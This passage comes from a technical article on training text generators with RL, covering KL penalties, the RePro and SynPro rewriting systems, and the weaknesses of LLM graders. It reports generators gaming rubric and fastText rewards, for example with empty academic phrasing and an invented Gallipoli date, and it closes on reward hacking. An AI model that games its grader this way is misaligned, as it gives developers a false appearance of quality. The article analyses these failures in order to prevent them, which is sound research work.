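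Choosing the best of *n* drafts also moves the generator's output away from the reference model. The usual formula for this KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 nats for ten drafts. That is less than the 2.3 nats for keeping only the top 10% of texts, because about a third of the time none of the ten drafts is in the top 10%. The formula can overstate the divergence when there are few possible texts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with exact values in small examples, where the true divergence levels off as *n* grows.

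### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Nobody can calculate the KL divergence between two large language models exactly, because the sum covers every possible text. Developers usually estimate it by sampling texts from the generator and averaging the difference between the log probabilities the two models assign to each text (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

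Both models assign probabilities token by token, so the difference in log probability for a text is the sum of the differences for its tokens. Suppose the generator gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.05. The differences are 0.22, 0 and 1.39, for a total of 1.61 nats. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually applies at the end of the text, while the penalty is spread across its tokens.

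This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a text that the reference was more likely to write than the generator. Many RL libraries therefore use a version that John Schulman proposed in 2020. If *ρ* is the reference's probability divided by the generator's, Schulman's estimate is

*ρ* − 1 − log *ρ*.

It has the same average and is never negative. For the last token above, it gives 0.64 instead of 1.39. But Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unlimited. They propose computing the exact KL divergence at each position from the probabilities that both models already assign to every possible next token, so that only the preceding text is sampled. This estimate is never noisier than the plain one, and it made training steadier when they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews.

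Even an estimate that is right on average can change the model's parameters in the wrong way. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the plain estimate and Schulman's in two positions. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises. The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

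| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Correct update on average; stable | No effect on average except noise; often unstable |
| Schulman's | Incorrect update; training collapsed | Incorrect update; stable |

GRPO made the bottom-right combination popular, but at *β* = 0.05 the top-left combination did better with both models. The average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. Two developers who both report *β* = 0.05 may therefore have constrained their generators quite differently.

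### Which direction, and what happens to variety

Swapping *q* and *p* in the definition changes the result. The standard penalty, KL(*q* ‖ *p*), is called reverse KL. It averages over the generator's texts and is high when the generator often writes things the reference would rarely write. Forward KL, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), averages over the reference's texts and is high when the generator has stopped writing things the reference would write.

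The difference between reverse and forward KL matters for rare material. In the earlier corpus of 1,000 documents, 100 rare facts appeared in one document each. Suppose a reference model writes documents in the same proportions as that corpus, and a generator never writes the 100 documents with rare facts but keeps the other 900 in the same relative proportions. The generator's reverse KL from the reference is −log 0.9, about 0.1 nats, but its forward KL is infinite.

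For this reason, textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", because it favours a few likely kinds of output, and forward KL as "mass-covering". Some experiments fit this description. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with reverse KL solved problems in a single style, while models trained with forward KL used several. But more variety isn't always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better mathematics results with reverse KL, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task needed.

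GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook description doesn't fit RL well, because the penalty also changes the target. With a small *β*, either direction of the KL penalty can produce a target concentrated on a few texts, so a generator can lose variety even if training works perfectly. Texts with equal scores also keep their relative frequencies from the reference model. If A and B both scored 4, A would stay twice as common as B at every *β*. To make them equally common, the developer would have to raise B's score by *β* log 2, which is 0.69 points at *β* = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues apply this kind of correction to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. In their tests, it increased variety without lowering quality.

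A model can also lose variety because it can't represent the target, as Dymetman demonstrates with sequences of three tokens. Each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token using only the one before it, so it can't check the last token against the first. At *β* = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at *β* = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. A filter would have kept all nine valid sequences, with about half the probability on the six other than 000, 111 and 222. Large language models are far more flexible, so the example doesn't show how strong this effect is in practice.

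### Which model the penalty applies to, and which it refers to

The generator's KL penalty affects the text that goes into the training set. The student usually learns that text by ordinary next-token prediction, with no KL penalty of its own. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* notes that training this way on filtered samples minimises forward KL from the filtered distribution to the student. The student therefore tends to reproduce whatever change the filter made.

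A developer could also penalise the student for moving away from its own starting point, which would mainly protect what the student had already learned. Lambert's *Regularization* describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which a model's loss of earlier skills closely tracked its KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task. But this penalty limits all new learning, so it would slow the student in learning correct dates as well as incorrect ones. It also makes little sense for a student that starts from random parameters, because it has not yet learned anything to protect.

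Developers can instead keep a model close to a set of texts. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI added next-token training on pretraining documents to the RL objective, because RL had worsened the model's results on public benchmarks.

The choice of reference also matters. Lambert writes that the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model, though papers often call it "the base model". Shah and colleagues, for instance, say they use the initial base model as the reference in all their experiments, though one of these starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

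A true base model approximates the mixture of text in its corpus, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to write tidy, helpful answers. If the reference is instruction-tuned, even a very strong penalty won't restore the variety of the web, because it keeps the generator close to that tidy style. If the reference is a base model, it may give a good rewrite a low probability because it doesn't follow instructions reliably.

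### How developers set the penalty now

Ziegler and colleagues were the first researchers to train language models with RL from human preferences. Lambert recounts in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that in 2019 they chose a target KL and adjusted *β* during training instead of fixing it in advance. They raised *β* by up to 2% per update when the KL was above the target, and lowered *β* by up to 2% when the KL was below.

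Later developers mostly switched to a small constant *β*. The training library open-instruct uses 0.05. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value in RL with automatically checked answers and treats *β* = 1 as a stress test.

Several recent recipes drop the penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use no reference model. Research experiments often omit the penalty too. For example, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) set *β* to zero in its main runs. When Lambert's team trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe.

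Other experiments found a similar trade-off. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty of 0.04 delayed collapse in mathematics training but gave considerably lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that the penalty preserves variety and helps generalisation if the starting model is capable, but can hold back a weak one.

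A KL penalty can hurt performance much more on one task than on another, even for the same model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a KL penalty with replay, which retrains the model on correct solutions found earlier. On a task called PantryPlan, where the starting model's answers were already varied, a penalty of 0.3 gave much more variety than replay. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded was also slightly higher, at 0.83 against 0.80. On MathIR, the same penalty again gave more variety, but that chance was only 0.21, against 0.82 with replay.

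An agent may take dozens of steps, so developers often save time by training on text that a slightly older copy of the model wrote. Lambert says the gap between this older copy and the current model now causes more instability than distance from the original model. Recent recipes ignore tokens on which the two copies differ too much. A reference penalty can still help. Shah and colleagues found that a *β* of only 0.005 stabilised some training runs of this type that failed without it.

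Resetting the reference is a compromise between keeping the penalty and dropping it. The developer periodically replaces the reference with the current generator, and the penalty then applies to divergence from that new reference. Each stage can look cautious while the generator moves further from the original reference. If every stage reaches its target, two stages at *β* = 1 lead to the same target as one stage at *β* = 0.5. In the three-text example, C's share would rise from 10% to 34% after one stage, 66% after two and 86% after three.

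In tests with rewards based on human preferences, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets beat both a constant *β* and a *β* that shrank on a matching schedule. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the model near text that the reward model scored accurately in the previous stage, which a shrinking *β* doesn't ensure.

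Most of the recipes that omit the KL penalty train models on tasks where a program can check the result. Lambert gives this as a reason the penalty plays a smaller role, since rewards from such checks are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. A generator that writes training documents usually depends on a rubric grader instead, so the success of penalty-free training on mathematics and coding is only weak evidence that such a generator doesn't need a penalty.

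## What happens when a grader and a KL penalty are used together?

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a small generator to rewrite web pages, including many that a quality filter would normally discard. The reward combined a rubric grader with three checks against the original page, and a KL penalty kept the generator close to its reference model. Their later system, SynPro, added a reward for text that the student model has not yet learned. In both projects, they retrained the generator without some of the rewards and measured what changed in the text and in students trained on it. They did not vary the penalty in the same way, so these experiments are much better evidence about the rewards than about the penalty.

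### RePro's objective

The generator receives a web page and a prompt asking for a paraphrase without menus, adverts or claims that the page doesn't contain. It writes eight versions, and each version earns the reward

*r* = 3(*D*′ − *D*) + *M* + *S* + *L*.

*D* and *D*′ are the overall scores, from 1 to 5, that DataMan gives the page and the rewrite. The other three terms are faithfulness rewards, and each is either 0 or 1:

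- *M*, for meaning, is 1 if the rewrite's BERTScore with the page is at least 0.65. BERTScore uses a language model's internal representations to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other.
- *S*, for structure, is 1 if a language model judges that the formatting has survived, so that a bulleted list is still a bulleted list.
- *L*, for length, is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the page.

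A rewrite can fail all of these checks and still earn a high reward. If DataMan gives a page 3, a rewrite that scores 4 and passes all three checks earns 3 + 3 = 6 points. A rewrite that scores 5 and fails all three also earns 6, and it would earn more if it passed even one. The sum works only because a generator can often improve a page's wording without changing its content, and so earn 9 points with a rewrite that scores 5 and passes every check. In training, the rewards for quality, meaning and structure rose together, while the length reward stayed high throughout.

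GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each version's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels *D*, which is the same for all eight versions. Because of the division, *β* sets the penalty per nat of divergence in standard deviations of the reward. RePro sets *β* to 0.005, so moving 20 nats from the reference is worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. This penalty is weak, since RePro's *β* is an eighth of the common value of 0.04.

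### What the rewritten pages did for students

Yu and Xiong started with 72 billion tokens of DCLM-RefinedWeb, a version of Common Crawl cleaned by rules but not filtered by a model. They used fastText, a small classifier that scores text by its short word sequences, to select the best 7.2 billion tokens of organic text. RePro rewrote the whole pool, and the same classifier selected the best 7.2 billion tokens of rewrites. Students of 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on both selections combined. For a 2.8-billion-parameter student, Yu and Xiong doubled all the token counts.

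The experiments compared two generators, OLMo2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, with three other ways of reusing web pages. WRAP prompts a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. ProX has a model write short editing programs that mostly delete text. ReWire prompts a 70-billion-parameter model to reason at length about a page and then write an improved version. Each score below is an average over 22 benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

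| Training data | 400M student | 1.4B student | 2.8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected organic text only | 0.190 | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| With WRAP | 0.195 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| With ProX | 0.196 | 0.290 | 0.357 |
| With ReWire | 0.201 | 0.290 | 0.356 |
| With RePro, 1B generator | 0.217 | 0.297 | 0.367 |
| With RePro, 4B generator | 0.217 | 0.299 | 0.363 |

RePro performed best at every student size. The best relative gain over organic text was 14.5% for the smallest student, 4.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. The largest student's gain rose to 4.7% after training on another 29 billion tokens. Training the 1B generator and rewriting the pool took 727 H100 GPU hours, compared with 63,360 for ReWire.

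Extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. Yu and Xiong trained a 1.4B student four times as long on organic text, enough to match RePro's total compute, and it scored only 0.279. Chance also seems an unlikely explanation at the smallest size, where the scores of students trained on three organic samples differed by less than 0.001. However, Yu and Xiong lacked the resources to repeat the whole rewriting process, so each RePro figure comes from one run.

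Much of the benefit came from pages that fastText had rejected in their original form. These pages supplied almost two thirds of the rewrites it selected, compared with less than a third under plain prompting.

### Removing the faithfulness rewards

The most informative experiment set the weights on meaning, structure and length to zero. The generator was still trained to raise DataMan's score, with a KL penalty. That score quickly rose to a high level, while all three faithfulness measures fell sharply.

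Yu and Xiong trained 400M students on the resulting text and on text from several other versions of the 4B generator:

| How the 4B generator was prepared | Student's score |
|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.198 |
| Prompting, with the rewards described in the prompt | 0.199 |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 rewrites by GPT-4o | 0.192 |
| The same fine-tuning, with the rewards described in the prompt | 0.203 |
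| RL without the faithfulness rewards | 0.195 |
| RL with all the rewards | 0.217 |

RL for quality alone therefore did not improve the student's score over prompting. The student scored 0.195 with RL and 0.198 with prompting, a gap too small to show that RL did harm, since changing only the prompted generator's sampling settings moved the score between 0.197 and 0.200. Adding the faithfulness rewards, with nothing else changed, made a much larger difference, raising the score from 0.195 to 0.217. Describing those rewards in the prompt barely helped, so the generator had to be trained on them.

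Removing the rewards one at a time shows what each contributed. The average BERTScore between a page and its rewrite was 0.69 with plain prompting, 0.75 with all the rewards, and 0.56 without the meaning reward. Without the structure reward, the generator put far too much text into Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. Without the length reward, it wrote much longer texts. DataMan doesn't compare a rewrite with its source, so it can easily rate a longer, neatly formatted article above the web page fragment it came from.

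The extra length can include invented facts, as happened with a page titled "5 Facts About Gallipoli". The page consists of five short bullet points about the First World War campaign, surrounded by stray website text. Without the faithfulness rewards, the generator turned it into a confident four-paragraph essay. Some of the additions are correct, such as the final withdrawal in January 1916, but the essay also states that the operation "commenced on May 19, 1915", a date that appears nowhere on the page. According to the Anzac Portal's *Gallipoli Campaign 1915*, a history published by the Australian government, Allied troops landed on 25 April, after naval attacks had already begun. A student cannot distinguish the invented date from the accurate material around it.

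The full method kept much closer to its sources. On 30,000 sampled pages, RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points in the original, more than those from WRAP or ReWire. But it still made some additions. For example, its Gallipoli rewrite begins one sentence with "Despite initial advances", though the page mentions no advances. Such phrases help a list read like prose, and this one is too small to affect any of the three faithfulness rewards.

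### A good filter can be a poor reward

The choice of grader also mattered. FastText was a much better filter for organic pages than DataMan. A 1.4B student trained on text selected by fastText scored 0.286, compared with 0.256 for DataMan's selection and 0.250 for a random sample. But when Yu and Xiong replaced DataMan with fastText as the quality reward, the fastText score rose sharply and then levelled off, because the generator had learned that an academic tone was enough to score well.

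The Gallipoli page became a paragraph describing the page itself. It contains the words that fastText associates with good writing but omits most of the facts. For example, it includes the phrase "the text provides a detailed account of the casualties" but gives neither casualty figures nor the year of the attack.

This is a practical example of the earlier distinction between filtering and RL. FastText was trained to rank pages that people wrote for their own purposes, where academic phrasing often accompanies real content, but a generator can produce the phrasing without the content. DataMan's 13 criteria were harder to satisfy that way, and rewrites from a generator trained on DataMan's score also did very well on fastText, which was not used in that training. This agreement is good evidence that the wording improved, but it is only weak evidence of factual accuracy because neither grader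 compares a rewrite with its source.

A third candidate failed for the opposite reason. Yu and Xiong tried rewarding each rewrite for its estimated effect on a student, a signal similar to the influence score in OptimSyn. The reward stayed low and eventually fell to zero as the generator stopped rewriting. Influence was useful only in SynPro, where it was one of three rewards.

Rewarding similarity to real text can also go wrong. *DP-RFT* (2026) trains a generator to imitate a private corpus. With similarity as the only reward, its text was closer to a collection of biomedical abstracts, but models trained on that text did notably worse. RePro partly avoids this by using a threshold. Once a rewrite reaches a BERTScore of 0.65, greater similarity adds no reward, so the generator has no incentive to copy the page word for word. RePro set the threshold at 0.65 after observing that about two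 thirds of the prompted rewrites already exceeded it.

### How much difference did the KL penalty make?

RePro's experiments don't show how much the KL penalty contributes, because Yu and Xiong report no run with a different *β* or with no penalty. They did vary the sampling settings, the quality reward and the DataMan weight. Weights of 1, 3 and 6 gave similar training curves, though at the highest weight quality rose faster and faithfulness was less stable. A penalty of 0.005 did not preserve the meaning of pages when the grader rewarded only quality, but the text might have drifted further without it, and a stronger penalty might have reduced the drift. The short training run, 2,000 steps with a small learning rate, may have limited how much the generator changed more than the penalty did.

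The prompting results give some idea of what a stronger penalty could achieve. As *β* grows, the best generator approaches the reference model, which is the prompting baseline when given the same prompt. That baseline had an average BERTScore of 0.69, and its student scored 0.198. A strong enough penalty would therefore have undone most of the fall to 0.56. It probably wouldn't have reached the full method's 0.75, because the reference model's own output doesn't stay that close to the page.

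A strong KL penalty would also preserve the reference model's flaws in format and length. Both of RePro's starting models had already been tuned to follow instructions. When prompted to paraphrase, Qwen3-4B tended to flatten Markdown into plain text and shorten pages into something like summaries. When trained with all the rewards, the generator produced output closer to organic pages in both format and length than the reference model did, so in these respects it became more realistic by moving away from the reference.

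### SynPro's reward for what the student hasn't learned

SynPro addresses a different shortage. Yu and Xiong gave each student only a tenth of the organic text that a model of its size would ideally train on: 0.8 billion tokens for a 400M student, 2.2 billion for a 1.1B student and 4 billion for a 2B student. Two generators, both starting from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, produced extra text from this small corpus. One rephrased pages and the other reformatted them as questions and answers. The KL weight was again 0.005, and the reward was

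*r* = *D*′ + *F* + 3*I*,

where *D*′ is DataMan's score, *F* is faithfulness and *I* is influence.

For rephrased pages, *F* multiplies RePro's three checks together, so failing any one of them gives 0. This is stricter than adding them up, but a page that fails can still match the total of one that passes, because one extra point from DataMan makes up for the loss. The three checks don't suit questions and answers, which are supposed to look different from the page, so Yu and Xiong trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge for these on 10,000 labels from a larger model. The judge read the page and the questions together and decided whether the page supported the answers.

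The influence reward estimates how much a new text would help the student at its current stage. A direct test would train the student on each text and measure the fall in its error on a fixed set of reference tasks, which is far too slow for RL. SynPro reverses the order. It trains a copy of the student on the reference tasks once, and then computes

*I* = (student's error on the text before) − (student's error on the text after).

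For a small training step, the two procedures give nearly the same result. If *g* is the gradient of the student's error on the new text, *h* is the gradient on the reference tasks and *η* is the step size, then training on the text lowers the error on the tasks by about *η* *g*·*h*, and training on the tasks lowers the error on the text by about the same amount. Both reductions are usually small for text the student has already memorised, because it has hardly any error left on that text.

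When a student stops improving, SynPro retrains the generators against that student, adds the new text to everything produced so far and continues training the student. The process settled after three rounds. Yu and Xiong compared each student's average accuracy on nine benchmarks with that of a student trained only on repeats of the same small corpus and one given as much fresh organic text as it needed.

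| Student | Repeating the corpus | With SynPro | With fresh organic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1B | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2B | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

The two larger students did better on benchmarks with SynPro than with fresh organic text, but this doesn't mean that the synthetic text was more realistic than organic text, because benchmarks consist of questions and question-and-answer text is good preparation for them. A fairer test of realism is how well a student predicts unseen organic text, and SynPro helped there too. The 1.1B student's prediction error on the Pile, a large collection of mostly human writing, was 2.77 with SynPro and 2.92 with repetition alone. Yu and Xiong don't give the figure for a student trained on fresh organic text.

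An ablation study with the 400M student removed parts of SynPro one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The results below show how much of the gap between repetition and fresh organic text each version closed.

| Version of SynPro | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 79% |
| Without the influence reward | 52% |
| Without the faithfulness reward | 39% |
| Without any RL | 39% |
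| Without the quality reward | 26% |

As in RePro, RL without a faithfulness reward left the student no better off than prompting the untrained generator. Removing the quality reward was worse, since a generator rewarded only for faithfulness and influence produced less useful text than one with no RL. A faithfulness reward therefore can't replace a quality grader, though each corrects flaws the other misses.

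The choice of similarity measure mattered much less. Replacing BERTScore with a different similarity model closed 77% of the gap. Starting the generator from a checkpoint of the researchers' own pretrained model instead of OLMo2-1B-Instruct closed 68%.

### When moving away from the reference improves faithfulness

SynPro's two generators responded in opposite ways to losing the faithfulness reward. Yu and Xiong compared them on 1,000 pages that neither had met in RL:

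| Generator | Average BERTScore of rephrased pages | Faithful questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, which is also the reference | 0.68 | 34.8% |
| RL without the faithfulness reward | 0.52 | 55.0% |
| RL with all the rewards | 0.75 | 96.1% |

Training without the faithfulness reward made rephrased text less faithful to its source, much as it had in RePro, but it made generated questions considerably more faithful. The likely reason is that the untrained model was so bad at writing questions that some of its mistakes made the text incoherent, which lowered its DataMan score. The untrained model could already paraphrase tolerably well, so a higher quality score had to come from other changes, such as added material.

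Whether a KL penalty protects faithfulness depends on how faithful the reference model is at the task. A very strong penalty would have kept rephrased pages near 0.68, well above the 0.52 that resulted from quality and influence alone. In question writing, it would have kept the generator near a model that was faithful about a third of the time, and blocked the improvements to both 55.0% and 96.1%.

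The 96.1% figure needs some caution, and not only because the same judge supplied the reward. In validation, the judge agreed with the labels 95% of the time, so its error rate is larger than the 3.9% of outputs it rejected. An answer can also be supported by the page without answering the question. In one of SynPro's examples, the question asks what the Delphi method is, and the answer, which the page fully supports, is that it was developed in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s in the military domain.

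The cluster and perplexity checks described earlier both suggest that the reference was less realistic than the fully trained generator. But the cluster check used only eight clusters, so each is very broad. A rewrite could change every date on a page about Gallipoli and still be grouped with pages about history. Yu and Xiong also didn't report either check for a generator trained without the faithfulness reward, so we can't credit the improvement to that reward alone.

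The influence reward also shifts the mix of questions by design. Between the first generator and the last, the share of questions asking for a specific fact rose from 45.3% to 54.1%, while questions calling for analysis or comparison became rarer. Yu and Xiong interpret this as the generator filling gaps in the student's factual knowledge. If so, the shift is useful, but the mix then follows the student's needs rather than the proportions of the source material.

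All these results come from small models: the largest student had 2.8 billion parameters and the largest generator had 4 billion. Yu and Xiong lacked the computing resources to train an 8-billion-parameter generator. A more capable reference model might well write faithful questions without special training, which would make a KL penalty more helpful and a faithfulness reward less necessary.

### What a faithfulness reward leaves out

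Strict faithfulness is also less clearly desirable when the generator is more capable. ReWire's 70-billion-parameter model added material to the Gallipoli page, including the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, which is true but unfaithful to the page. In the 1.4B comparison, the student trained with ReWire's text scored highest on tests of world knowledge, with 0.312 against 0.298 and 0.303 for the two versions of RePro. When Yu and Xiong had a 30-billion-parameter model write questions and answers with no faithfulness reward, the 400M student also scored higher than RePro's on world knowledge, but lower overall. They attribute such gains to knowledge passing from the large generator to the student. A faithfulness reward discourages true additions as well as false ones. This is probably worthwhile with a generator of one to four billion parameters, whose additions are less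 reliable, but it becomes less worthwhile as generators improve.

The reward also doesn't favor correcting a mistake that is already on the page. The Gallipoli page puts the dead at 43,000 British and 15,000 French, and RePro's full method copied both numbers. The Australian War Memorial's *The cost* gives 26,054 deaths for the United Kingdom and 9,787 for France. Historians disagree about these totals, and the Anzac Portal warns that sources count casualties differently, but its highest figures are 27,736 for Britain and British India together and 10,000 for France. The page's figures for all Allied dead add up to 70,770, far above even the Gallipoli Association's higher estimate of a little over 58,000, which includes 12,000 French.

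RePro's only change to this sentence was to call the numbers "casualties", a word that often includes the wounded, where the page calls them "deaths". This made the sentence vaguer and left the figures wrong. Replacing 43,000 with about 26,000 would have made the rewrite more accurate but less faithful to the page, and it would have earned no extra reward for meaning, structure or length.

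## Which errors does a grader let through?

RePro's rewards let through the inflated Gallipoli casualty figures because none of them used information about how many soldiers died. A grader with better information might have rejected the figures. But a grader can also accept an error because it shares the generator's biases, because RL has trained the generator to make errors the grader accepts, or because the error shows up only across thousands of documents.

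### Errors the grader doesn't recognise

Recognising a mistake often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. A grader without that knowledge still has to give a verdict, and it tends to reward features that usually accompany a right answer, such as fluent wording and a confident explanation.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters, using 1,200 answers that experts had marked for correctness. Most of the questions came from finance professionals. In one, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. What is the expense for the year ending 31 December? The correct answer is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the full $21,000 spread evenly over two years. A grader that doesn't know this rule has no obvious reason to reject $3,000, which sounds sensible because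 it is all the business has paid by then.

Krumdick and colleagues had language models pick the correct one of two answers. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o's results depended heavily on whether it could answer the question itself:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly |
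|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Giving the grader an expert's answer removed most of the gap, while giving it GPT-4o's own answer helped only where that answer was right. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better with expert answers than GPT-4o could without them.

These judges are a few generations old, and newer models can answer more of the questions, but the weakness persists in more recent work. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges gave credit to too many wrong answers across three languages. In some settings, adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of the verdicts, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements.

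Graders mostly err by accepting wrong outputs. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Suppose 10% of a batch of documents is wrong, and a filter accepts 96% of the good documents and 75% of the bad ones. The share of wrong documents then falls only from 10% to 8%.

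For text made from a source document, the obvious remedy is to give the grader that document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three graders with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Their prices differed by a factor of at least ten, but their scores differed by only about 0.02 in either condition, far less than the gain of about 0.2 from supplying the source.

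In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its retrieved passages didn't give enough information. A judge without the passages found nothing wrong in three attempts. With them, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a price range per square foot. Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text.

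Extra material can also make a judge worse. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge a correct reference summary alongside a news article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A synthetic document also has many acceptable versions, so the source page is a safer guide than another model's rewrite of it.

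A judge's feedback can make answers worse if the judge doesn't have the instructions the answers must follow. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model revised its answers using feedback from such a judge, and the share of constraints they met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it feedback raised the share from 84% to 87%.

The reference answers given to a grader also have to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. When they gave judges deliberately altered references on questions GPT-4o could answer, average agreement with experts was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference.

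Judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by swapping the correct name in a reference answer for a wrong one. It reports that many judges then relied on what they had learned in training, and that changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Relying on training might help if a source page contains a misprint, but it does harm when a developer wants documents about an invented town, because the grader may mark down text that matches the specification.

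Expert answers also take a long time to produce. In Krumdick and colleagues' project, each question and answer took about an hour to write and verify. Some developers hope to use a few expert labels to correct the bias in many automatic verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can more than halve the number of true labels needed to measure the model's performance.

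### Errors the grader and generator share

If the same model writes and grades a document, it can miss a mistake because it still lacks the knowledge it needed to avoid it. The model may also favour its own style. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when the judges had written those answers themselves. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own, and smaller when it had an expert's.

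A judge's preference for its own writing can also extend to a student model trained on that writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to answer the same 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers, and had the three original models judge the students against one another. Each judge scored answers it hadn't written, but one of the students had been trained on its text.

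Li and colleagues' leakage score measures how much a pair of judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it in relative terms. The score averages this excess over both judges in the pair. These are the results across two benchmarks:

| Pair of models | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
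|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias grew with the proportion of synthetic data in the student's training mix and was stronger on subjective questions. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama may mean that neither favoured its own student, but two judges with the same preferences would also score near zero, because the measure only detects differences between them.

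Preference leakage mainly distorts the evaluation of synthetic data. A developer who uses the same model to generate training text and to judge the student may mistake output that resembles the judge's own style for an improvement. This is a reason to trust Kulikov and colleagues' legal results, which had an independent grader, more than their computer science results.

Graders from other model families reduce the problem, and a panel of several families should reduce it further. If three graders each accept 30% of wrong documents and their mistakes are independent, 2.7% of wrong documents will get past all three. The actual share will be higher, because models are trained on much of the same web text and make some of the same mistakes.

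In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how often judges accept the same wrong computer programs, using tests to establish which programs worked. Three judges from two model families accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the wrong programs. Requiring all three to accept a program would have lowered the best judge's 25.7% to 6.9% if their mistakes were independent, but the actual rate was 16.4%.

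Graders' mistakes also overlap on medical rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 mistakes that a specialised grading model made on HealthBench criteria. On these, three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if mistakes were independent.

Which errors get through also depends on how a panel combines its verdicts. AICET found that majority voting helped only slightly, since most of the judges were too lenient, and proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output. When filtering, a developer can be stricter and let any single judge veto a document. If each of three judges accepts 96% of good documents, at least 88% of them will still pass all three. The developer can generate more text to replace the rest, although the veto may remove unusual documents most often.

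### Errors that training finds

RL can turn a grader's rare mistakes into common ones. The formula in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the causes of a judge's score:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

A judge's bias includes anything it rewards apart from quality, such as length or a confident tone. RL can raise the score by improving the text or, in reward hacking, by exploiting the bias.

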